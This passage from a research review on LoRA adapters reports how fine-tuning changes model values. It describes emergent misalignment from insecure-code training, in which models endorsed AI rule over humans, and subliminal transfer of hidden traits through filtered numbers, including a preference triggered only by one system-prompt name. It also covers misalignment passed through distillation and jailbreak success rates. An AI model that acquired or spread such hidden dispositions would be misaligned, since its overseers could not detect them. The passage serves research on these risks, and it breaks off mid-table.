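The constant part of the LoRA adapters and the separately trained shift adapters changed activations in related directions on the nine behaviours. Their average cosine across all 18 models was 0.53, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.07 for a LoRA adapter with random weights.

A cosine of 0.53 still corresponds to an angle of 58 degrees, so the effects can differ. When Gröger and colleagues rotated the shift for one trait towards the shift for another, half the improvement was lost after 26 degrees. Conversely, example answers in the prompt often produced the same behaviours as LoRA, even though the constant part of their effect was almost perpendicular to LoRA's. Two adapters with similar directions may therefore have changed different dispositions, and a researcher who wants to know whether both made a model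 favour self-direction has to test the advice it gives with each.

### Storing something new or drawing out something old

The success of a constant vector doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because the vector can store new information. For instance, shift adapters learned roughly 200 entries of an arbitrary lookup table. To distinguish storing new information from drawing out an existing ability, Gröger and colleagues tested the adapters on cases missing from training.

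One table assigned an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet. After training on eight letters, a shift adapter gave the right word on 28% of prompts with those letters and 0.1% of prompts with the other 18. LoRA scored 48% and 0%, so both adapters had stored only individual entries. On the four traits, however, a shift adapter trained on eight examples achieved 59% of the improvement from 80 examples, measured on instructions that weren't in its training data. Eight examples can't contain a persona's answers to every instruction, so the rest must have come from the model.

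LoRA can also build abilities that a model does not yet have. The researchers trained early published checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA adapters could produce 40 to 42 of these systems, while shift adapters could produce only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, shift adapters could produce 38 to 41. The models used in value experiments were trained on far more text than that, so they probably already contain most of what a value adapter needs.

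Survey-trained adapters pass a weak version of this test, because they lowered the ratings of statements they had not been trained on. This is some evidence that the adapters draw out something already in the model rather than store something new. But they may only have drawn out a rule about which digit to write. Training a shift adapter on the same survey data and testing it on Reddit verdicts would show whether adding a constant vector is enough to change a judgement as well.

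The results also suggest that, in the value studies where activation steering did little, the researchers may have found a poor vector even if a better one existed. On the nine behaviours, trained shifts scored 0.68, and the best vectors extracted from activations scored 0.17. On the traits alone, the scores were 0.45 and 0.20.

### Singular values and intruder dimensions

The activations suggest that adapters mostly draw on old abilities, but the weights look different. To compare them, researchers break a matrix into its singular values and singular vectors:

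$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term resembles one of the adapter's pairs, in that it takes the part of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along $u_i$. For example, a matrix that triples distances from east to west and halves them from north to south has singular values of 3 and 0.5. Because the input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions, the breakdown is essentially unique as long as the singular values differ, unlike the split into $A$ and $B$.

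In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each trained matrix with all the singular vectors of the original matrix. They mainly studied LLaMA2-7B, trained on code or mathematics, and the smaller RoBERTa-base, trained on six classification tasks. After full fine-tuning, nearly every strong vector still matched an original one. After LoRA, some strong vectors had low cosine similarity to every original vector. The researchers call these intruder dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048 when the model was trained on mathematics.

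An intruder dimension is usually a mixture of the matrix's original directions, because the original directions of a square matrix with 4,096 rows normally span the whole space. An equal mixture of all 4,096 has a cosine of only 1/64 with each, so it looks new when compared with any one of them. Hu and colleagues' finding that an update strengthened directions the matrix already contained is compatible with intruder dimensions if the intruder mixes many directions that used to be weak. The new mixture can also trigger an old ability in later layers, so finding new directions in the weights is consistent with finding old abilities in the activations.

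### What intruder dimensions do to forgetting

LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting by how much worse RoBERTa became at predicting text like its pretraining data, and by LLaMA2's scores on unrelated tests. The difference remained when RoBERTa had learned its tasks equally well with both methods. At high learning rates, however, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. Across those RoBERTa runs, the number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97.

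To find out whether the intruders caused the forgetting, the researchers changed their strength after training. For the strongest intruder in each matrix, they computed

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

The factor $\lambda$ scales the intruder, from unchanged at 1 to removed at 0. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening original vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good causal evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting, because the intervention affects one component and the comparison rules out a general benefit from weakening strong vectors.

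LoRA's advantage disappeared when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter before starting the next. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and the model forgot earlier tasks faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. Someone who merges a security adapter into a model and then trains a self-direction adapter on the result would face a similar risk.

Models trained with $\alpha$ set to twice the rank had fewer intruders and forgot less than those with $\alpha$ fixed at 8, and they learned the tasks equally well. The main value studies mostly use twice the rank, the better of the two settings.

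None of these tests measured values, and forgetting how to predict ordinary text is different from losing concern for others. It would be easy to weaken the intruder dimensions in a value adapter too. Nie and colleagues' security adapter for Llama also shifted ratings for the other nine values. If weakening its intruder dimensions restored those ratings while security stayed low, the unintended changes would have a separate cause in the weights that a researcher could remove.

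### Reading the training objective from the weights

If training leaves a recognisable structure, an inspector might identify a harmful adapter without running the model. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried this with 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, most of them in these groups:

- 10 trained with SFT on good answers
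- 8 trained with DPO to prefer the more harmful answer
- 6 trained with DPO to prefer the less helpful answer
- 10 built directly from steering vectors, without training

All the adapters had rank 8 and covered the query and value matrices. A simple classifier used the size of each update, the spread of its singular values and the directions of its strongest singular vectors to separate every pair of groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

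The classifier could have got its perfect scores by recognising the training method, because the good adapters came from SFT and the harmful ones from DPO. The fairest comparison is between the two DPO groups, which shared all their settings, but that test used only five adapters. Three of one kind and two of the other make six pairs, and random scores would put all six in the right order one time in ten. Paul also concludes that the training objective can be identified from value matrices but not from query matrices, based on AUCs of 0.83 and 0.50, which here mean five and three correct pairs out of six.

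The adapters within each DPO group were also far from independent. They used the same random seed and differed mainly in the number of training steps, so a test adapter probably resembled one in the training set that had been trained for more or fewer steps. The two groups also learned from different conversations, so their weights may have reflected the subject of the data instead of the objective. DPO on the harmlessness pairs in their normal order would distinguish between these two explanations.

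The link to behaviour is somewhat better supported. On 330 harmful requests, a safety classifier judged that the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied 26.6% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% for the good adapters and 15.3% for those trained against helpfulness. In the first group, compliance rose with training time, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and levelled off at the longest runs. Over 24 adapters, the weight-based classifier's drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. Much of that correlation could come from the gap between the groups, so it doesn't show that the score can rank two adapters trained in the same way.

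A classifier trained on DPO adapters failed completely on adapters built by steering, rating every one of them as healthier than every DPO adapter. The steering-built adapters made the model repeat tokens instead of writing sentences, so they weren't a realistic test. Still, an inspector would have no reason to trust the classifier on an adapter whose training history is unknown, which is when it would be most useful.

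### Features at ranks 4 to 32

Because singular vectors rarely correspond to anything a person could name, researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions that do. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a set of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. One feature might be active on text about money, and another on French text.

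Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 for the base version of Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 general instructions, with $\alpha$ set to twice the rank. The study subtracted the original model's activations from the adapted model's at six layers and analysed the difference using an existing dictionary of 16,384 features for the original model. The table shows the results for layer 38 of 42.

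| Rank | Active features per token | Also active in the original model | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.3 | 6.3% | 321 |
| 8 | 33.7 | 5.6% | 345 |
| 16 | 35.0 | 4.9% | 321 |
| 32 | 41.7 | 4.1% | 331 |

A higher rank spread the change over more features at this depth without making it larger. At layer 18 the number of active features rose and fell with no clear pattern, so the trend doesn't hold at every layer.

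At every layer and rank, the ready-made dictionary's error in describing the differences was larger than the signal, so an output of zero would have been more accurate. New dictionaries that Prasanth K trained on the differences had errors of 34% to 65%. Prasanth K interprets these results to mean that adapters produce features that tools built for the original model partly miss. But the ready-made dictionary was trained on whole activations, and a difference between two activations is an unusual input for it. It might fail just as badly on the difference between the original model's activations for two ordinary prompts, and only that comparison would show whether LoRA is responsible.

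The comparison between the two dictionaries has a similar problem, because its baseline is too low. The study matched each new feature to the most similar old one and found a median cosine of about 0.066 at every rank reported. It gives zero as the baseline for random directions. That is right for a single random pair, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions also has a cosine of about 0.066. Most new features are therefore no closer to the old ones than chance. They may be genuinely new, or they may be dictionary entries that training hardly used, which stayed near their random starting values.

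### Does safety training have a space of its own?

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that LoRA puts refusal training into directions largely perpendicular to those the model uses for everything else, so the model can become safer without losing ability. If values worked the same way, an adapter could change a model's attitude to security without changing the quality of its advice.

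The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA as ways to do supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The training data were about 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. Each cell gives percentages for the original model, full fine-tuning and LoRA, in that order. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

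| Model | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1 / 0.1 / 7.8 | 70.4 / 67.2 / 69.5 | 71.2 / 60.4 / 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 / 0.1 / 0.5 | 54.5 / 9.3 / 53.5 | 45.8 / 32.6 / 45.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7 / 0.0 / 7.2 | 56.8 / 6.3 / 53.4 | 10.0 / 0.4 / 12.6 |

LoRA gave the better compromise between ability and resistance to jailbreaks, which agrees with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results on reasoning models. Adding 12,000 general examples to full fine-tuning restored much of the lost ability, but then 15% to 29% of the jailbreaks succeeded. LoRA was less effective with DPO, where 11% to 40% of jailbreaks succeeded.

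Something other than lost knowledge probably caused the collapse under full fine-tuning. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would score about 25%, well above 9.3% or 6.3%. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that these models often refused harmless instructions. Full fine-tuning may have taught the models to refuse too readily, which a lower learning rate or a shorter run could also prevent. If so, we can explain the difference between the methods without a separate subspace.

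We should expect directions to be nearly perpendicular by default, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. An update also can't be perpendicular to every direction a full-rank matrix uses, only to the strongest ones. The researchers' comparison with other adapters is therefore more informative than the angle alone. The safety updates were closer to perpendicular than updates for code or finance, and they did the least damage to general ability.

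Even a perfectly perpendicular update to one matrix would not isolate a value from the rest of the model, because later layers take the whole residual stream as input. For example, an adapter could lower the importance of security through a direction that the original matrix barely uses, and the next feed-forward module could still combine that change with information about the user's savings, insurance or children.

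## When narrow training changes values that were not its target

Training an adapter on one value can change others. When Nie and colleagues trained a Llama adapter on the value of security, the model's ratings of the other nine values also shifted. Lulla and colleagues' training on Machiavellianism also raised psychopathy. These side effects were closely related to the subject of the training. In emergent misalignment, however, a model trained on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples behaves harmfully on subjects that the examples never mention.

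### Insecure code and eight unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't acknowledge. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Some replies supported misogyny, extremist politics or the rule of AI over people.

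A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. According to Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, the first report gave a misalignment rate of roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, reached about 50%.

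The Qwen result came from rank-32 LoRA adapters on all linear layers. The GPT results may not involve LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service updates the weights.

The result matters for the question of depth because the change carried over to a different format without anyone intending it. An adapter trained only to write code changed what the model said about people and politics, whereas some of the survey-trained adapters changed the model's ratings but not its verdicts. Maiya and colleagues' misaligned persona also behaved badly, but its constitution specified that behavior.

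A broad change can still be weak. About 95% of the Qwen model's coherent replies did not count as misaligned, so a user who asked it about leaving her secure job would usually get ordinary advice. Drake and Eberstadt trained the model on plain text without the usual chat markers, and its misalignment rate was 4.8% in that format but 2.1% in its normal chat format.

### From rank 1 to rank 64

Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of four ranks on the same insecure code, using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. They sampled 800 replies at each rank. The first column of percentages gives the misaligned share of all replies. The second gives the misaligned share of coherent prose replies, since models trained on code sometimes answer a question with code.

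| Rank | Misaligned, all replies | Misaligned, coherent prose | Insecure code | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

Broad misalignment fell at every step. The narrow behaviour, writing insecure code, increased overall but not at every step, since rank 32 produced no more of it than rank 1.

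Their explanation relies on a direction in the model's activations, which they call a misalignment persona. They found it by subtracting the average activations on aligned replies from those on misaligned ones. A classifier could detect the direction in the base model too, so it existed before instruction tuning. They propose that a low-rank adapter lacks the capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code. Training instead strengthens the existing persona, which makes insecure code somewhat more likely but also affects replies on other subjects. At a higher rank, training can build the dedicated mechanism without relying on the persona.

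The activations fit this account. The cosine between the persona direction and the total change in activations fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64. But even at rank 1, only about 3% of the squared size of the change lies along the persona direction.

Pushing the untrained model along the persona direction lowered the training loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. The persona therefore helps to predict the training answers. But the slope was −0.37 on secure code, so most of the benefit has nothing to do with security holes.

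### Other readings of the rank result

A shift from prose to code could lower the misalignment rate by itself, because a reply in code seldom counts as misaligned. If all the misaligned replies were prose, the published percentages imply that coherent prose made up about 66% of replies at rank 1, 77% at rank 32 and 42% at rank 64. If prose replies had been misaligned as often at rank 64 as at rank 1, the overall rate at rank 64 would have been about 6.6%. The actual rate was 1.3%, so the shift to code explains less than half of the drop from rank 1. It explains none of the drop between ranks 1 and 32, because the share of prose rose.

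The claim that rank 1 offers too little freedom is harder to accept. A rank-1 adapter on all seven matrices in each layer of Qwen2.5-32B has about 8.4 million parameters. If the 6,000 answers averaged 500 tokens, they would total 3 million tokens, and by Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb the adapter would have more than enough capacity. Perhaps the number of directions available in each matrix is the limit, but the ladder doesn't isolate that.

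Step size may have changed along with rank. Drake and Eberstadt used rank-stabilized scaling, so if $\alpha$ stayed the same, training at rank 64 started with steps eight times as large as at rank 1. A learning-rate search at each rank would show whether rank or step size matters. Other comparisons have the same problem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) compares a single rank-1 adapter with rank-32 adapters on all the target modules, but $\alpha$ is 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 64 for the rank-32 adapters, and the learning rates also differ.

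The most serious concern is random variation between training runs, because each rank had only one run. At rank 32, single runs gave 5.1% and 4.75%, while four other runs averaged 3.4%. One repeat of the insecure-code training produced only one misaligned reply among 251 coherent prose replies. The overall downward trend is plausible, but the differences between neighbouring ranks may be due to chance.

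The pattern also did not appear in the smaller 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, where broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. If a shortage of capacity caused the effect, one might expect more of it in smaller models. Drake and Eberstadt answer that the persona is not a useful shortcut in smaller models, since the loss slope at 7 billion parameters was close to zero. Most value experiments use models of about this size, so these results give little reason to choose a high rank for them as a precaution.

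### Full fine-tuning and harmful advice

Full fine-tuning on the same insecure code produced almost no broad misalignment. Over four runs each, the instruction-tuned model's misalignment rate was 3.41% with rank-32 LoRA and 0.34% with full fine-tuning. The base model's rates were 1.84% and 0.06%, respectively. Across three learning rates and one to three passes through the data, full fine-tuning never produced misalignment in more than 1.6% of coherent prose replies, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

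After full fine-tuning, the activations moved slightly away from the persona, with a cosine of −0.10. The same happened after training on secure code, so the shift comes from the method rather than the flawed examples. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that full fine-tuning is not simply LoRA at a very high rank.

Full fine-tuning did not give the same protection with other training data. When the researchers replaced the code with bad medical advice, about 22% of the fully fine-tuned model's replies were misaligned, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. They then compared four datasets and had the examples rated for how openly harmful they were.

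| Training data | Rated harmfulness | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Training on openly harmful examples does not cause broader misalignment in proportion to how harmful the examples are. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the result depends on both how close the task is to general misalignment inside the model and the capacity of the training method. They admit that their direct measure of this distance is weak. Their explanation can also be adjusted too easily to fit results that seem to contradict it. For example, other researchers found that full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt reply that code may be closer to misalignment in that model, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure that distance.

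How the training text framed the task also mattered. Using an idea from Tan and colleagues, the researchers added a note to the insecure-code examples that presented them as a requested security exercise. With rank-32 LoRA, broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero in the instruction-tuned model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. The code was the same, so how far misalignment spread depended partly on what the examples implied about the assistant's reasons for writing it. Similarly, in value training, an answer that tells someone to resign might teach the model respect for that person's independence or indifference to their risk, depending on the reasons the answer gives.

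Removing the persona direction during training is less dependable. It reduced the effect of training on insecure code, but in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, pushing activations away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%, a result that held across three training runs. Training apparently compensated for the push, which left the model more misaligned once the researchers stopped applying it.

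### Task, topic and opportunity

Drake and Eberstadt's datasets differ in both subject and type of request. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied the two independently. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four types of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), which gave 12 sets of 4,100 training prompts. They trained each LoRA adapter on harmful answers to the prompts in one set and tested it on all 12.

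Misalignment spread mainly across subjects within the same task. An adapter trained to tutor badly in medicine also tutored badly in finance and sport, but it did less harm when the user wanted a critique. Training on either advice or tutoring strongly affected the other, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. The main results are for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-7B followed the same pattern.

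An adapter trained to give bold career advice may therefore be more likely to change advice about insurance than to change a summary of an article about careers. This is the overlap argument from the rank-1 example, applied to prompts whose similarity depends more on the type of request than on the subject. It could also help explain why the released character adapters showed less of their personas in emails than in chat.

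Prompts also differ in how much room they leave for a harmful answer. A language model rated this from the prompt alone, and prompts rated as leaving more room had higher misalignment rates after training. For example, it is easier to recommend a reckless investment than to write a harmful summary of a page of mathematics. Part of the difference between tasks may therefore come from how easily they allow a harmful answer, rather than from how far the adapter's effect reaches.

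Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences so that they could control similarity directly. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, and the researchers arbitrarily labelled one misaligned. As before, changing the task reduced the spread more than changing the subject. Across six tasks, the effect of training also spread further when the model already performed the task well, perhaps because it then uses the same computation for every subject.

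Pretraining data mattered for hard tasks. When the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, spread to other subjects rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. The artificial answers carry no moral meaning, so the experiment is well controlled, but it leaves out whatever makes harmful advice on different subjects similar in a real model.

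### The starting model's tendencies

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined whether a misaligned model's behavior reflects that of the pretrained model. They trained LoRA adapters, mostly on 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, and tested them on up to 1,414 everyday questions. If fine-tuning merely brought back tendencies from pretraining, the fine-tuned model should give its worst answers to the same questions as the pretrained model.

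The average correlation between the two sets of harmlessness scores was a modest 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation between questions. The model's activations on a question before the narrow training were a better predictor. In a regression, they explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after the training. The starting model therefore influences where misalignment appears, but much of the pattern comes from the training data or from chance.

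The researchers also compared how training changed the activations on training prompts and on test prompts. The shifts went in similar directions, even though the prompts were about different subjects. At the last token of each prompt, activations that overlapped more before training tended to shift in more similar ways. The algebra of a low-rank update predicts this pattern, and here it appeared in real adapters. However, the evidence is correlational, and a shift in activations on a prompt does not necessarily make the reply harmful.

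In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, a lower loss on the training data went with more broad misalignment. This is compatible with the rank ladder, where better learning of insecure code went with less broad misalignment, because Zhang and colleagues compare how far training has progressed, mainly on openly bad advice, while Drake and Eberstadt compare adapters of different rank on code. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule for risky financial advice, and found no schedule under which the model learned the advice equally well with much less broad misalignment.

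Narrow training can cause broad misalignment even without harmful examples. In one study, two datasets paired real chemistry questions with human answers, one using the most upvoted answers and the other the most downvoted. Training on either dataset produced some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers produced more. Experiments therefore need a control trained on good answers, since some of the damage may come from further training of any kind. Small adapters can also weaken the refusals that a model learned in safety training.

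### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect called subliminal learning. Unlike in the earlier cases, nobody could find the flaw by reading the examples.

The standard experiment starts with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The researcher tells the teacher in a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything except numbers. The student trains on the rest without seeing the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA for their open models.

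Nief and colleagues repeated this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 10,000 examples and a range of ranks. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, while the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. The preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The table shows how often a student named a wolf in one set of runs. The original model named a wolf 8.9% of the time.

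| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with "wolf" | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 22.0% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA. AI research agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) found the same rise and fall for cats. They also restored the preference at rank 128 by training adapters only in layers 0 to 13, which suggests that changes in later layers can interfere with the transfer.

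"Artifact" may be too strong a word. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured how much more probable the trained answer became in Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. Log-probability rose by 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, or factors of about 48 and 31. All 12 students gained at every rank tested. Even fully fine-tuned students generated cats more often than the original model. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because this one used training sets ten times as large, and a change in probability can be visible long before it alters many sampled replies.

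### One vector and a matching prompt

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry a preference. Let $h_0$ be the original model's activations and $h_s$ the student's, and let $x$ be a request for numbers. They define two average shifts:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

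$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_s(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, and training shifts the student's. During training, the direction of the student's shift moved steadily closer to that of the teacher's. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine with the cat-loving teacher's shift was only about 0.1.

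On this account, adding the teacher's vector makes the model more likely to talk about cats and also, for no meaningful reason, slightly changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the talk of cats from the data but leaves the changes in the numbers. The student can best imitate the numbers by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Because the link between the vector and the numbers is specific to one model, the trait seldom transfers to a different model.

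Interventions support this. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait transferred. Resetting the student's activations along its own learned direction removed more than half of the effect. Across 16 animals, the traits that a steering vector could produce were generally the ones that transferred, with a correlation of 0.75. These results agree with Gröger and colleagues' finding that much of what a LoRA adapter adds is the same for every input. But part of the effect remained after the reset, so one vector does not fully explain the transfer.

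A transferred preference can also be narrow. When Nief and colleagues trained a wolf student at rank 8 under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, it named wolves in 97.9% of replies under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under the usual prompt, which calls it Qwen. In students trained with the Qwen prompt, switching the adapters on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, and switching them off only there removed most of it. Judged as a change in values, this is shallow, because it depends on a word unrelated to animals.

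Researchers who train values into models should therefore check which model, if any, wrote their training data. Such hidden transfer is unlikely in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's work, because much of the material they used to train Llama was written by a different model, GPT-4o. In Dhoot and colleagues' work, each student model learned from a frozen copy of itself, and hidden transfer works best under that condition. If the constitution about risk also gave the copy an unintended leaning, the student could acquire it even though the text showed no sign of it.

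### Misalignment passed through harmless answers

Askin and colleagues obtained similar transfer with general misalignment, which is closer to a value than a liking for wolves is. They trained a teacher on harmful answers, then trained a student from the same original model in one of three ways. In SFT, the student imitated the teacher's written answers. In the second method, it matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each point in those answers. In on-policy distillation, the third method, the student wrote the answers itself and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student had chosen.

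The prompts were either broad everyday requests or mathematics problems. In the first two methods, a filter removed visibly misaligned answers to the broad requests. The table gives average misalignment rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The model started at 6.7%, and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

| Training method | Broad requests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
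| Matching all token probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

An answer can pass a filter and still be slightly worse than the original model's, and the student can learn from many such small differences, which makes the results on broad requests less surprising. The mathematics experiments are a better test of hidden transfer. Their results are much weaker, even though they used over six times as many examples per pass, but still well above 6.7%. The rate was 21.8% when the text consisted of the dataset's own reference solutions and the student was trained to match the misaligned teacher's probabilities on them.

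The researchers filtered out the student's harmful answers while training Qwen3-14B with on-policy distillation, but the misalignment rates did not fall. The main cause therefore can't be that distillation amplifies visibly harmful answers that the student occasionally writes.

The next experiment used one teacher's probabilities on text written by another model. Both models had learned harmful behaviour, one as a medical tutor and the other in summaries about sport. The columns show how often the Qwen3-14B student was misaligned on three kinds of request.

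| Teacher | Source of the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | Medical tutor | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% |
| Medical tutor | Sports summarizer | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% |
| Sports summarizer | Medical tutor | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% |
| Sports summarizer | Sports summarizer | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% |

The rows with the same teacher are nearly alike, whatever the text. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears, while the data determine how much of it transfers to the student. When a student learns from another model's probabilities, whoever runs the training therefore has to check the teacher as well as the text.

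The effect of biased examples may still depend on the training that follows them. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) briefly trained small Qwen and Llama models with rank-8 adapters on numbers from an owl-loving teacher. The Adam optimizer keeps a running average of recent gradients, and this average continued to change the weights after the owl data ended. Xu then continued the training in different ways from the same point. On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the stored average led to a preference for owls under one continuation (+0.658 in log-likelihood), the opposite under another (−0.658), and almost no effect under a third (0.008). Xu had designed these continuations to produce different effects, but the direction also varied across 42 ordinary continuations from seven training runs, with a positive effect in 29 and a negative effect in 13.

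## Whether the new values persist under new formats, pressure and further training

In Xu's experiment, a preference for owls grew or shrank depending on later training. The same could happen to values that researchers teach on purpose. To find out, they need a measure that tracks behaviour, and the usual questionnaires may not.

### Questionnaires and everyday replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured the ten Schwartz values in eight open models in two ways. In the first, the models filled in the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The second used 104 real requests, such as opinion questions and personal dilemmas, each with five prepared replies. Earlier, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing a value if people who hold that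 value tend to identify with it.

The model writes nothing in the second test. Its score for a value $v$ is

$$\text{score}(v)=\frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{s\in S_v}\;\frac{1}{|R_{v,s}|}\sum_{y\in R_{v,s}}\log P(y\mid s)$$

where $S_v$ is the set of requests with at least one reply that expresses $v$, and $R_{v,s}$ is the set of those replies to request $s$.

The two questionnaires ranked the values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the ranking from replies were only 0.31 and 0.28. Scores for items on the same value were also less alike in the replies. On the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item was meant to measure explained 53% of the variation in item scores, against 23% for shuffled labels. In the replies, it explained about 4%, no more than chance.

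One explanation is that models can tell what a questionnaire item measures. When the researchers asked seven models whether an item measured a given value, the average F1 was 0.69 on the 40-item questionnaire and 0.09 on the replies. They then rewrote the items to hide the value. For example, an item about making one's own decisions became one about turning down a well-paid job because someone else would set the schedule. After the rewrite, the intended value explained 43% of the variation, down from 53%, but the share fell in only five of the eight models, so the result is suggestive at best.

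The reply scores are also flawed, because they depend on length. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so at an average of −1.5 per token, a 100-token reply scores −150 and a 50-token reply scores −75. A value whose replies are long will rank low regardless of which values the model favours. Averaging per token changed some of the correlations, but the results of the two questionnaires still agreed significantly more with each other than with the reply scores. Among people, questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with, so the questionnaires and the replies measure something in common.

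### What instruction tuning did to the scores

Song and colleagues also compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They used the probabilities of the numbered answers, because base models don't reliably fill in a questionnaire. After instruction tuning, ratings for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness (a personality trait) rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. The matching scores from the models' replies rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero.

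| Model pair | Benevolence rating | Universalism rating | Agreement with replies, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
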